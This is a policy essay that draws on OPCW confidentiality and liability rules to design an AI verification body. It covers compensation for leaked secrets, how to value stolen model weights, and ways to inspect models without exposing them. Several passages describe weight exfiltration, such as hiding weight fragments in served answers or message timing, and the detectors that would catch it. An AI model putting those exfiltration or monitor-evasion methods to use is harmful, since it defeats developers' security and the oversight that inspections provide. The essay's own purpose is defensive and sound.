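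Giving one official so much responsibility has practical advantages. The Director-General can cut off a suspect's access within minutes and limit how many people learn the secret. He is also accountable to the member states for the whole system. An AI body should let one official act in emergencies, but give the later decisions to people who had no part in the disputed work.

| Task | At the OPCW | In an AI body |
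|---|---|---|
| Start an investigation | Director-General, or a member state's allegation | Inspector general, or an allegation by a state or developer |
| Stop an ongoing leak | Director-General | Head of the body, with outside review within days |
| Gather evidence | Director-General or a senior official he chooses | Inspector general with separate staff |
| Decide whether there was a breach | Director-General | Independent three-member panel |
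| Choose a penalty | Director-General | Head of the body, within limits set by the panel |
| Waive immunity | Director-General | The panel, after consulting possible prosecutors |
| Review a disputed finding | No separate step in the breach procedure | Scientific reviewers who did not work on it |

The member states, rather than the head of the body, should appoint the inspector general and panel members for a single fixed term. Anyone investigating the head should not depend on him for money, files or permission. The panel would hear the accused before deciding, even if she had left the organisation.

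This arrangement would cost more and bring more people into contact with sensitive information. A small body could reduce the cost by sharing an inspector general with another international organisation. Investigators do not always need to read the secret. If somebody posts an exact copy of a weights file online, investigators can confirm the match by comparing fingerprints while the original stays with the developer. A slightly altered copy would not match, so they would need to examine it at the developer's premises.

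The investigators must also be able to examine the developer's access records, because the developer might blame inspectors for a theft by one of its own employees. The developer should have to preserve those records as soon as it makes an allegation. It should be able to report a suspected breach directly to the body, without first persuading its government to complain. The body should cut off suspicious access within hours, even if it takes longer to decide who was responsible.

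## Compensating those harmed by a breach

Suppose the investigation finds that an OPCW analyst sold the thiodiglycol plant's yield figure to the foreign competitor, which used it to win contracts that would have earned the company $20 million in profit. The analyst may lose her job, but the company still has to recover its loss from someone other than the OPCW. Paragraph 22 of the OPCW Confidentiality Annex exempts the organisation from liability for any breach of confidentiality by its staff.

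### The OPCW's exemption from liability

The exemption was already in the draft treaty by November 1991, when Greco drew attention to it without explaining it. It was probably meant to protect the OPCW's finances. The organization's regular budget comes from its members' contributions and has recently been about €70 million to €90 million a year. Losing one lawsuit over a valuable chemical process could use up the money for a year's inspections, and the members, including the victim's own government, would have to replace it. A state that disliked inspections could also file claims to obstruct them.

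The OPCW's exemption from liability leaves one company to bear the whole cost of a leak, although every member state benefits from the inspections. It also gives the OPCW less financial reason to prevent leaks, though the organization still needs governments' trust.

General international law gives organisations less protection from liability. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted draft articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under these articles, an organisation is responsible when its staff, acting in their official role, break one of its international obligations, even if they disobeyed instructions. The organisation then owes full reparation. But the articles let special rules replace the general ones, including an organisation's own rules on its dealings with its members, such as paragraph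 22.

The treaty provision binds only states that accepted it. This limit hardly matters for chemical weapons, because nearly every country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI verification body might begin with far fewer members. A government outside its treaty could argue that the general rule still applied to harm done to its companies.

States have agreed before to share liability for damage caused by an international organisation. Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, an organisation that launches satellites can be liable together with its member states. The victim's government must claim from the organisation first, but can turn to the members if it has not received the agreed sum within six months.

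*OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff* considers whether paragraph 22 could also excuse the staff. The Annex gives little support for that reading, because paragraph 22 mentions only the organisation and paragraph 20 requires the Director-General to discipline staff who breach their duties. Paragraph 22 also doesn't cover leaks by member governments. Whether it covers hacking is less clear. If a hacker gets in because the Secretariat neglected its network, a lawyer could argue that the failure was the OPCW's own and not a breach "committed by" anyone on the staff. The company would still struggle to find a court to hear the argument, because international organisations are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts.

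### Suing the analyst or the competitor

The analyst has immunity too, so the company can sue her only if the Director-General waives it. Even if the company wins, she probably cannot pay. Inspectors earn up to about $130,000 a year, and $20 million is more than 150 years of that salary.

The competitor is a better target for a claim because it has money and profited from the breach. OPCW rules help a little. If the Director-General finds that a company gained a particular advantage from a breach, the company's government may have to take legal action against it. If that government is outside the treaty, the Director-General can only try to persuade it to act, and must first ask the Executive Council or the Conference for permission.

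Criminal cases do not compensate the victim. Tanzman and Kellman report in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (2000) that South African regulations allow up to ten years in prison for breaking the confidentiality rules. American law allows up to five, and the U.S. Code extends this penalty to OPCW staff. It also provides for offenders to forfeit property, which goes to the United States rather than to the injured company.

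### Trade secrets as property

A company has a stronger claim against its own government if the law treats its secrets as property. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides so that it could sell them. A 1978 law let the agency use one company's data to assess a competitor's product and publish much of the data. Monsanto argued that this was a taking of its property, for which the US Constitution requires just compensation.

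The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property in this sense. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it. Disclosure can therefore destroy the property even though the owner still has all the data.

Monsanto won only in part, because the Court held that its claim to each set of data depended on what the government had promised when it received them. Between 1972 and 1978, the government was bound by law to keep data confidential if the company marked them as trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. The company had no claim for data it submitted from 1978, because it knew that the agency might disclose them and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell. The Court also declined to stop the disclosures, since the company could ask for compensation afterwards.

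A treaty that promises secrecy may thus create a right to compensation that a vaguer treaty would not. A country could avoid paying compensation by requiring developers to accept the risk of disclosure as a condition of training large models. American law prevents this for chemical inspections by forbidding the government to make a contract or benefit conditional on anyone waiving constitutional rights in connection with the CWC.

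### The American compensation law

An OPCW inspector is not an American official, so a leak by an inspector would not ordinarily count as a taking by the United States. In 1998, Congress passed a law, now section 6713 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, that treats what OPCW staff do under the treaty as action by the United States for a public purpose. The law also bars the government from pleading sovereign immunity, its usual protection against lawsuits.

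If the thiodiglycol plant were in Louisiana, the company would first notify the State Department, which is the US national authority, and then have to wait a year before suing in the Court of Federal Claims. During that year, the department must look for a diplomatic or other remedy. The waiting year would not count against any legal deadline.

If the company offers enough evidence in court that an OPCW official's act or omission led to the unauthorised loss of its secret, the government has to disprove the claim. This helps the company a good deal, because it cannot search the OPCW's records. The government does not control those records either, so it may have to pay for leaks it cannot explain.

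The judges must weigh the secret's value and significance, how available it already was, and how far it depends on patents or other protected rights. They must also consider whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This last factor is useful for an unusual chemical process but would be less useful for AI, where several developers often reach similar results independently within months.

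The same section allows lawsuits for torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence, and lets American companies sue a foreign firm that obtained or used the stolen property. However, a judgment is worth little if the firm has no American assets and courts in its own country refuse to enforce it. The law covers only acts "under color of" the treaty, so a government lawyer might argue that it doesn't apply to an analyst who sells a secret four years after leaving the OPCW.

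Once it has paid, the United States tries to get its money back. It may sue a foreign country that directed one of its nationals on the inspection team and then refused to repay Washington. It must also impose sanctions:

| Who | When sanctions apply | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| An OPCW employee from another country | The United States has been held liable for what she did or failed to do | Ten years |
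| A foreign company or person | They knowingly helped or encouraged her to disclose the secret | Ten years |
| A foreign government | The President finds persuasive information that it knowingly did the same | Five years |

The sanctions include bans on loans and arms sales. Sanctions on people and companies also freeze their assets in the United States. Paying full compensation can end the sanctions early, and the President can waive sanctions on governments for national security reasons.

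The employee's sanctions do not depend on intent, so a careless clerk could lose access to American banks for ten years, while a company that profited without knowing about the leak would face no sanctions. An AI body should not copy this rule, because it needs scarce specialists from many countries, and few would accept a job in which an honest mistake could freeze their savings.

### Other countries' laws and claims between states

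According to Tanzman and Kellman, many countries recognise confidential business information as property, which their governments may not take without fair compensation. Others protect it through contracts or through laws against unfair competition and breach of confidence. In those countries, a company can usually recover only from someone who wronged it, and its government may have only admitted an inspector, as the treaty required.

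Foreign owners usually get the same protection as local ones, so they get almost none in countries where local firms have almost none. The international treaties on copyright, patents and trademarks that Tanzman and Kellman examined contain no procedure for a dispute of this kind. An owner can also lose protection by voluntarily showing a secret to someone with no duty to keep it, so a developer should check an inspector's secrecy agreement before showing the inspector a training log.

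The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality leaves compensation to national governments. According to the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, the policy's drafters thought in 1995 that approving it would make the unfinished work on compensation no less urgent. More than thirty years later, a company's chance of compensation still depends largely on where its factory is.

The company can also ask its government to bring a dispute before the Confidentiality Commission. The Commission expected to hear complaints against the OPCW itself. Early on, it recommended that the Permanent Court of Arbitration act as its registry because, according to the OPCW, it thought that using the Secretariat's own lawyers could look like a conflict of interest. But the Commission's conclusions are normally not binding, and the exemption in paragraph 22 is an obstacle to any payment by the OPCW. A dispute is more promising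 if a member government leaked the secret, since the exemption does not cover governments. The company still depends on its own government to make the claim and pass on the money, and that government may prefer to keep good relations with the other one.

No company appears to have been publicly reported as receiving payment for an OPCW breach. The Director-General's annual confidentiality report should describe any breaches and what he did to redress them, but it need not include a settlement between a company and its own government. The best-known payment connected with a breach is the tribunal's award to Whelan, one of the people accused of it.

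### What leaked model weights are worth

Leaked weights would be harder to value than a lost chemical contract. The cost of training is the easiest figure to find. Researchers at Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. But a developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so its loss is the advantage of being the only one with the model, rather than the money it spent on training.

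Suppose a model is expected to earn $500 million a month in profit for 20 months, until a better one replaces it. It is then a $10 billion asset on release day. Suppose also that a thief's copy takes 40% of the remaining profit.

| When the copy appears | Profit still to come | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 months | $7.5 billion | $3 billion |
| After 15 months | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| After 5 months, but rivals would have matched the model 6 months later anyway | $3 billion from its remaining lead | $1.2 billion |

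These figures are all invented, but they show how much depends on guesses about the future. The two cases in which the copy appears after five months differ by $1.8 billion only because of different assumptions about when rivals would have caught up. The developer would call witnesses to say that its lead was long, and whoever had to pay would call witnesses to dispute that.

One way to avoid this argument is to settle the value beforehand. Each developer could declare what its weights are worth, pay a yearly contribution in proportion, and never claim more than the declared sum. Exaggerating the value would raise its contribution every year. A developer could still declare too little to save money, but it would then be choosing to bear the risk of a larger loss itself. The body would have to keep the declarations secret, because they would reveal which models each developer expected to succeed.

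### Who could pay

A $10 billion loss would equal roughly a century of the OPCW's budget. The expected yearly loss is much more manageable but still large. If, for illustration, the chance of losing the whole asset is 0.1% each year, the expected loss is $10 million a year, about a tenth of the OPCW's annual budget, for just one model. At 1%, it would be $100 million a year.

Averages can also be misleading, because the loss would come all at once. Suppose five developers each have a $10 billion model and each pay $10 million a year into a fund. After ten years the fund holds $500 million before interest, and the chance that at least one model has been stolen is about 5%. If one has, the fund can pay a twentieth of the claim, and paying all of it would take 200 years of contributions.

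| Option | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State guarantee | One or more governments | Can cover very large losses | The government may delay or dispute the claim |
| Pooled fund | Developers, governments or both | Money is ready before a leak | Too small for a major theft |
| Insurance | Insurers, in return for premiums | Spreads the risk beyond the members | Insurers have almost no past losses to learn from |
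| Capped liability | The AI body, up to a fixed sum | Gives the body a reason to be careful | The developer bears everything above the cap |

The American law already works as a state guarantee with no fixed limit. The United States and China could probably afford to cover their own developers. But a small country that hosts a foreign developer's data centre might owe more in compensation than it collects in taxes from the whole project. That risk would give it reason to refuse the data centre or the inspection unless the developer's home government shared the guarantee.

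Pooled funds work best when losses are frequent and fairly small. The international funds for oil spills are a useful precedent. Companies that receive oil by sea finance these funds, which pay for damage beyond what the shipowner's insurance covers, up to a fixed limit. Tankers have spilled oil many times, so the funds have a long record of claims, but nobody has a comparable record for model weights held by inspectors.

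Insurers would also struggle to price this risk. The OPCW has operated for 29 years, and a body with a 10% yearly chance of a major loss would still have about a 5% chance of getting through that period without one. A clean record of that length would not let an insurer tell a 0.1% yearly risk from a 2% risk, though the premium for the second should be twenty times higher. Many policies against hacking also exclude at least some attacks by governments, which an AI body should fear most. Insurance could still be useful for smaller losses, such as a leaked chip inventory.

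A cap would probably be the easiest option for governments to accept, because they would know the most they could owe. But under a $100 million cap, the developer that lost $3 billion would recover about 3% of its loss.

The options work better together. In the $3 billion case, the AI body could pay the first $50 million from a reserve, a loss large enough to make it careful but not to close it down. A pooled fund could pay the next $450 million. The government that admitted the inspectors, with help from the developer's home government if necessary, would cover the remaining $2.5 billion, provided the developer had declared a value at least that high. Whoever paid could then sue the thief or the government behind the thief.

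The developer should receive money from the first two layers within months, before disputes over fault are settled. The American shift in the burden of proof should apply only if the developer kept complete access records and met an agreed security standard, because a developer might wrongly blame the inspectors. Without these conditions, governments would be insuring developers against their own carelessness.

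### What money cannot repair

Compensation is designed for commercial loss. If a foreign army copies a model that helps plan military operations, money cannot restore the advantage the developer's government has lost. That government may not want a public claim, since proving the loss in court could reveal what the model can do and whether anyone noticed the theft.

Compensation can also arrive too late. A large developer may survive several years of litigation, but a small company with one successful model could go bankrupt during the one-year wait that the American law requires. By then its staff would have found other jobs, possibly with the competitor.

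The people most seriously hurt may have no connection with the developer or the treaty, for example, if a criminal group uses stolen weights to help make a pathogen. A fund limited to developers would pay the company but not these people. At least part of any fund should therefore be open to them, although even $10 billion would be small compared with the damage from a serious epidemic.

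## Protecting model weights

Compensation cannot undo the release of a dangerous model, and few funds could cover a developer's loss if its model weights were stolen. An AI verification body therefore needs ways to check models without exposing their weights.

Unlike a stolen process diagram, a copied model is a finished product, and nobody can recall it. Digital copying introduces no errors, so every copy works as well as the original. The developer still has its own file and may not notice the theft. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that openly available weights can spread harmful abilities "rapidly and irreversibly", and that people can remove a model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. The warning is about weights that developers publish deliberately, but stolen weights would be just as hard to contain once they reached the internet.

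### What a limit on outgoing data can do

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time a thief needs to send it over a network depends on the connection:

| Speed of the connection | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |

A developer can therefore slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever the method of attack. Ten gigabytes would be 1% of the model above. Anthropic uses such limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

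Limits on outgoing data are harder to apply to computers that serve the public. A service that sends a billion answers a day, each about 2,000 bytes long, sends out 2 terabytes daily, twice the size of a one-terabyte model. A thief who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its answers can set a stricter limit without cutting off its customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests letting the most capable models answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests letting a message leave the server only if it matches an incoming request.

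Developers can also check whether each answer is one the model would have given. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that a developer can repeat after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level. In trials on four models, the test quickly detected altered answers that ignored the seed. But within the first 250 answers, it missed some attacks that took account of the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of a word).

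If an attacker leaked 0.03 bits per token from the imaginary service, and each answer had 500 tokens, stealing the whole model would take about 18 months undetected. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 17 answers. Limits and checks on outgoing data therefore protect a huge file well against theft, but they do very little to protect a small secret that unlocks it.

Model weights are easier to protect during inspections than in a public service because inspections produce so little data. If each inspection sent out no more than 1 megabyte of results, a thief would need a million inspections to get a 1-terabyte model out that way. The developer would still have to search people for storage drives as they left.

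### Six ways to check a model

An inspector can check some facts about a model without taking a copy. The methods for doing this differ in what she learns and in whom or what both sides have to trust.

| Method | What the inspector learns | What has to be trustworthy | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at the developer's site | The model's answers or a summary of them | The developer's computers | In use, usually with limited access |
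| Test in a jointly controlled facility | An agreed result | The inspection body's computers and both sides' guards | Proposed |
| Fingerprint of the weights | Whether two files are identical | The computer that reads the files | Ready |
| Trusted execution environment | An agreed result | The chip's maker and its physical protection | Demonstrated, but unsuited to the largest models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer, and that particular weights produced it | The mathematics and the software | Too slow for the largest models |
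| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether the records match | The computer that repeats the work | Prototype |

### Testing on site or in a shared facility

For a test at its own site, the developer disconnects a computer from outside networks, loads the weights and lets the inspector run an agreed test. Only the results leave the room, much as OPCW inspectors read sensitive diagrams at a plant and leave them there. Outside evaluators already test models without holding the weights, but Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that developers generally let them only question a model and read its answers. These evaluators can't tell which model is answering or whether someone has altered the software between them and the model.

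A jointly controlled facility would give the inspector better evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, explains how it could work. The inspection body supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust their results. The developer controls everything around them. It blocks radio signals and unauthorised cables, supervises the operators, searches people on their way out and limits how much data leaves. The developer then brings in the weights and the computers run the test. Afterwards, both sides should watch staff erase the weights.

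Baker and colleagues point out that the developer already runs the risk of a guard taking a bribe in its own data centre. Inspectors who follow up unexpected results are harder to accommodate, because they need to see intermediate findings and will remember them. The paper considers physically isolating volunteer inspectors, or replacing them with AI agents whose memories staff could wipe, though in 2025 it was unclear when such agents would be reliable enough.

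In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) include a shared facility in their plan for checking rules on what data centres compute. They judge that governments could not verify such rules today, but could after about five years of serious effort. This forecast concerns equipment that engineers have not yet built, although they deliberately start from pessimistic assumptions, such as rapid improvement in AI methods and governments using AI for secret work.

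The two sides could build the facility on the developer's premises rather than on neutral ground, so the weights would not have to leave the site.

### Fingerprints and near matches

A fingerprint, the short code computed from a file, is usually 256 bits long, however large the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a system in which software computes fingerprints for the model and all its files and lists them. In June 2025, engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced a common format for signing models (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025). Developers adopted these tools to protect their own products from tampering, so an inspection body could use them almost immediately.

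Any change to the file produces a different code, even if the developer has only rounded the weights to save memory. An inspector then knows that the file has changed but not whether the change matters.

Other software can measure how similar two models are, including a toolkit that Cisco released in April 2026. It classified 107 of 111 pairs of models correctly, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The toolkit recognised every ordinary derivative, including models with rounded weights or some extra training. All four mistakes involved drastic rebuilding, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers, and Cisco regards such cases as a fundamental limit of the method. Because the software compares the weights themselves, it would have to run at the developer's site with the inspector watching.

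Two models can have nearly identical weights and still behave very differently, because a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards. Inspectors should therefore compare the weights of different versions to decide which to test again, but should not skip a test because two versions closely match.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's operator. Baker and colleagues describe how it could let a developer and an inspection body work together without showing each other their secrets:

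1. Both sides examine the program that will run the test.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and the inspection body encrypts its questions. Only that program, on particular hardware, can unlock them.
3. The chip runs the program while keeping both sets of data hidden.
4. The chip signs a statement, known as an attestation, that the approved program produced the result.

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this. Harack reports that they inspected the code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He believes the method could already work on a large scale for ordinary commercial models.

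But he would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China. Researchers have documented physical attacks on isolated hardware. An attestation is only as reliable as the secret key that signs it, so both governments have to trust whoever designed the chip, made it and manages its keys. That could be very difficult for a Chinese inspector examining an American chip, or the other way round. The owner usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

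Model size is another problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, considers present versions generally unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Protecting against physical attack would also require enclosures that prevent tampering or at least leave evidence of it.

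For now, these environments are most useful as a second barrier inside a room where guards keep attackers away from the chips. They would make it harder for a dishonest guard to read the weights.

### Proofs and repeated work

With a zero-knowledge proof, neither side has to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer first gives the inspector a fingerprint of the weights. When the developer runs the model, its computers produce an answer and a mathematical proof that the weights with this fingerprint gave that answer. The inspector can check the proof on her own computer, and she learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

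The main obstacle is the computing work that proofs require. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, producing a proof has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than producing the answer. If a proof took 1,000 times the computing work, a test that keeps 100 chips busy for a day would need 100,000 chips for a day, or the original 100 for almost three years. *AViD Workshop 2026* also says that researchers have been closing the gap over the past two years, and that it is increasingly plausible that proofs will be produced as fast as a leading model can answer in the coming years. An inspection body could use proofs sooner on small models or on a few important answers.

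Repeating only a sample of the work takes much less computation. The developer keeps records of the questions its model received and the answers it gave. The inspector picks some at random, and a trusted computer runs those questions through the declared weights again. If the answers differ, either the records are wrong or another model produced the recorded answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that 3,200 random checks give a 96% chance of catching a developer that has misreported 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

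The same model can give different answers to the same question, even without cheating. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine rounds to whole numbers after each step, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from left to right, but to 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. Such differences can change one word of an answer and then everything after it. If an inspector has to allow for these differences, the developer has some room to hide a substitution or a secret message.

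Baker and colleagues identify six causes of these differences and a remedy for each. For example, the developer can save the random seed, repeat whole batches of questions together and use whole-number arithmetic. They conclude that exact repetition is feasible. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that overcomes the problem.

The developer could also falsify its records before the inspector chooses any. The fingerprinting design mentioned earlier would prevent this by having a device on the data centre's cables compute a fingerprint of everything that passes through. A passive splitter in the cable carrying those fingerprints to the inspector would give the developer a copy of the signal, so the developer could confirm that nothing else was going out. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The device would also rewrite details such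 as the timing of messages, in which a developer could hide data. Its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is still a design. It would not detect a cable that bypassed it, so somebody would also have to guard the building.

Whoever repeats the work needs the weights. The trusted computer therefore belongs at the developer's site, in a room that both sides control.

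### Instruments that answer only yes or no

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. The radiation from a warhead shows that it contains plutonium, but a detailed measurement could also reveal how the weapon works. Physicists therefore developed the "information barrier", a sealed box containing a detector and a computer. The computer compares the measurement with an agreed standard, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows inspectors only a green or red light.

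The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such instruments between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. No disarmament treaty has yet relied on one to identify real warheads. The host fears that the box secretly stores its measurements, and the inspector fears that it will show a green light for any object. To address these fears, the two sides can make several identical boxes and each take some apart. The inspector can also test a box on an object that should produce a red light.

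For AI, the box could be a guarded computer that runs an agreed test on the weights and outputs only "pass" or "fail". The inspection body could check the computer by using it to test a model trained to fail. Each result reveals one bit, while the weights in the earlier example contain 8 trillion bits, so nobody could reconstruct them from a few hundred results.

Smaller secrets are less safe because an inspector can learn them from fewer answers. With 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, an inspector can single out one possibility from about a million, which may be enough to learn how many layers a model has or how the developer arranged them. The two sides should agree in advance on what kinds of questions inspectors may ask and limit how many. Baker and colleagues also suggest software that lets a test run the model but stops the test from reading individual weights.

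As with other verdicts, governments should receive more than just a "pass". The body can also send them the method and the pass mark where these are safe to disclose, but the model's answers stay in the box.

### A developer that presents a different model

Even a perfect test is little use if the developer shows the inspector one model and runs another. MIRI's *Summary*, from an institute that favours halting the development of more powerful AI, suggests requiring proof that the tested weights and code are the same as those used in training or deployment. Fingerprints can prove this on computers that the inspection body can examine, but not on ones it doesn't know about.

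Baker and colleagues look for safety in numbers. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Hardware flaws and suppliers that one side distrusts |
| Taps on network cables | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
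| Physical sensors | Power use that does not fit the declared work | Imprecise measurements |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from employees | Violators may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from spies and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check it |

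The first three layers need much more research, and according to the paper, a determined developer could get around them until that research is done. The last three could start with little preparation and need no access to the weights. They also strengthen the technical layers, because a developer needs people to tamper with a chip or a sensor.

Many people could be involved if a company deceived inspectors about which model they were seeing. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. The inspection body could privately show some of these employees the declared fingerprint and ask whether it belongs to the model they work on. But a few trusted engineers might be enough to prepare a false model for the test, and automation may mean that fewer people know which model a company is really running.

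### Evidence instead of a copy

An inspection body with its own copy of the weights would have some advantages. It could repeat a test years later, when better tests existed, without asking the developer's permission. The developer could not delete the tested version or quietly replace it. Governments that distrusted the developer's computers could have the model tested on others.

Central storage would nevertheless make theft more likely, because the developer would still need its own copy to serve customers. If the archive and the developer's site each had a 1% chance of theft each year, the yearly risk to the model would rise from 1% to about 2%. One theft from the archive could also expose several rivals' models.

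Encryption makes a copy of the weights safer to store, but a thief who already had the encrypted file would need only the 256-bit key, which is so small that limits on outgoing data can hardly protect it. The body could split the key among several officials, but they would have to combine the parts for every test, and the decrypted weights would then be at its headquarters.

Central storage would also not prevent a developer from substituting a weaker model, because the developer could deposit that model in the archive. The body would still need evidence that the stored file was the model in use, and with that evidence, its own copy would add fairly little.

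These weaknesses support the rule proposed earlier, that the inspection body should never hold unpublished weights, even encrypted ones. It should hold fingerprints, test results and records of its checks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes a similar division, in which outsiders check a narrow set of claims agreed by the parties and the developer keeps its weights, data and evaluation sets.

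Keeping the weights at the developer's site requires extra rules against substitution:

- The developer registers a fingerprint when training ends and again for every version it puts into use, before it knows which ones the body will test.
- Inspectors use the public service anonymously and save the answers. The trusted computer later repeats a sample of them with the registered weights. If 1% of answers came from another model, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.
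- The developer keeps each tested version on a drive inside its own vault, under the inspection body's seal. Inspectors can't remove the drive, and the developer can't open it without breaking the seal.
- Employees can report a false fingerprint to the body in confidence.

The sealed drive allows later tests without central storage. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive, though guarding it would cost far more. Secret customers wouldn't find a model that the developer used only internally. To find one, the body would have to account for the developer's chips, as it would when looking for undeclared training runs.

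An AI body could begin inspections before every technical method is mature, because more physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). For example, inspectors could first watch staff load the registered file onto a disconnected computer and compute its fingerprint on equipment that both sides had examined. They could add a jointly controlled room next, and proofs once these were fast enough. Since more access lets inspectors see more of the data centre, the developer would have a good reason to help pay for methods that require less of it.

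A developer, or the government behind it, could still shut inspectors out in a dispute or destroy the sealed drive, leaving the body with no copy to test. The treaty should treat a broken seal or a refusal to run an agreed test as a violation in itself, and let the other members presume that the developer had something to hide. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation already works this way when a state refuses to cooperate. Accidents such as a failed drive will also happen, so the developer should have a few days to produce a second sealed copy with the same fingerprint.

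## Protecting training data and training records

A finished model's weights reveal little about how the developer trained it, so an inspector who has to check how much computing power the training used, or what data the model learned from, needs evidence from the training itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this evidence a training transcript. It contains the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The paper's method assumes that the inspector may see the whole transcript and will keep it secret. Few developers would accept that, and some of the confidential information in the transcript belongs to other people.

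### Four kinds of material

| Material | What it could prove | Whom a leak would harm | What the body needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the model learned from forbidden examples, such as code for breaking into computers | The people it describes, owners of licensed works, governments, the developer | A fingerprint, and a sample that software checks on site |
| Code | Whether the program uses only permitted methods | The developer | The findings of a check on site |
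| Record of the run (settings, checkpoints, logs) | Whether the run happened as declared, and how large it was | The developer, and the public if the model is dangerous | A fingerprint, a sample checked on site and a short summary |
| Records of chip use | Whether declared jobs account for the chips' time | The developer, its cloud customers, the host state | Totals for each job, and a sample of the details |

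Records of chip use are the easiest to share. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that keeps a register of its jobs. Inspectors confirm that the entries are correct, then work out whether enough chip time is left over for a forbidden run. But chips do very different amounts of useful work in an hour, from below 1% of their top speed to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. A developer could declare a permitted job that contains pointless calculations, skip them and use the time for something else. Power meters provide a rough cross-check. *AViD Workshop 2026* treats this imprecision as an advantage between rival countries because it gives away fewer commercial secrets.

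Code is much harder to protect, partly because it is small. A training program with 50,000 lines of 40 characters each takes up 2 megabytes, and probably less than 1 megabyte after compression. Under the limit of 1 megabyte per inspection suggested earlier for weights, an inspector could take out the whole program in one visit. The settings for a run might fit on a single page. The two sides therefore have to restrict both the kind of answers and the amount of data that leave the building.

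Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an AI system could read a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only findings about compliance. Inspectors would have to make sure it reviewed every version and that nobody could trick it. The wording of a finding could still reveal confidential information. One of Scher's examples, a report that some code contains a new training algorithm, would tell an inspector that the developer has one. Citing only the rule that the code may have broken would reveal less.

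A signed summary can sometimes replace the files. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes software that records file fingerprints during training and puts them in a signed list. The prototype handles only fairly simple tasks with tables and images. An inspector can use such a list to confirm which files the developer used, but still has to find out what was in them.

### Data that belongs to other people

A training set may include text by or about millions of people who have never heard of the developer, and neither the developer nor its government can consent on their behalf. Chemical inspectors also come across other people's information, such as the customer names on the thiodiglycol plant's invoices, but those customers chose to deal with the plant.

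Baker and colleagues give medical records and classified intelligence as examples of data that a verification scheme might require a developer to store. They warn that storing such data could cause leaks and conflict with data protection rules, even if no inspector opened the files.

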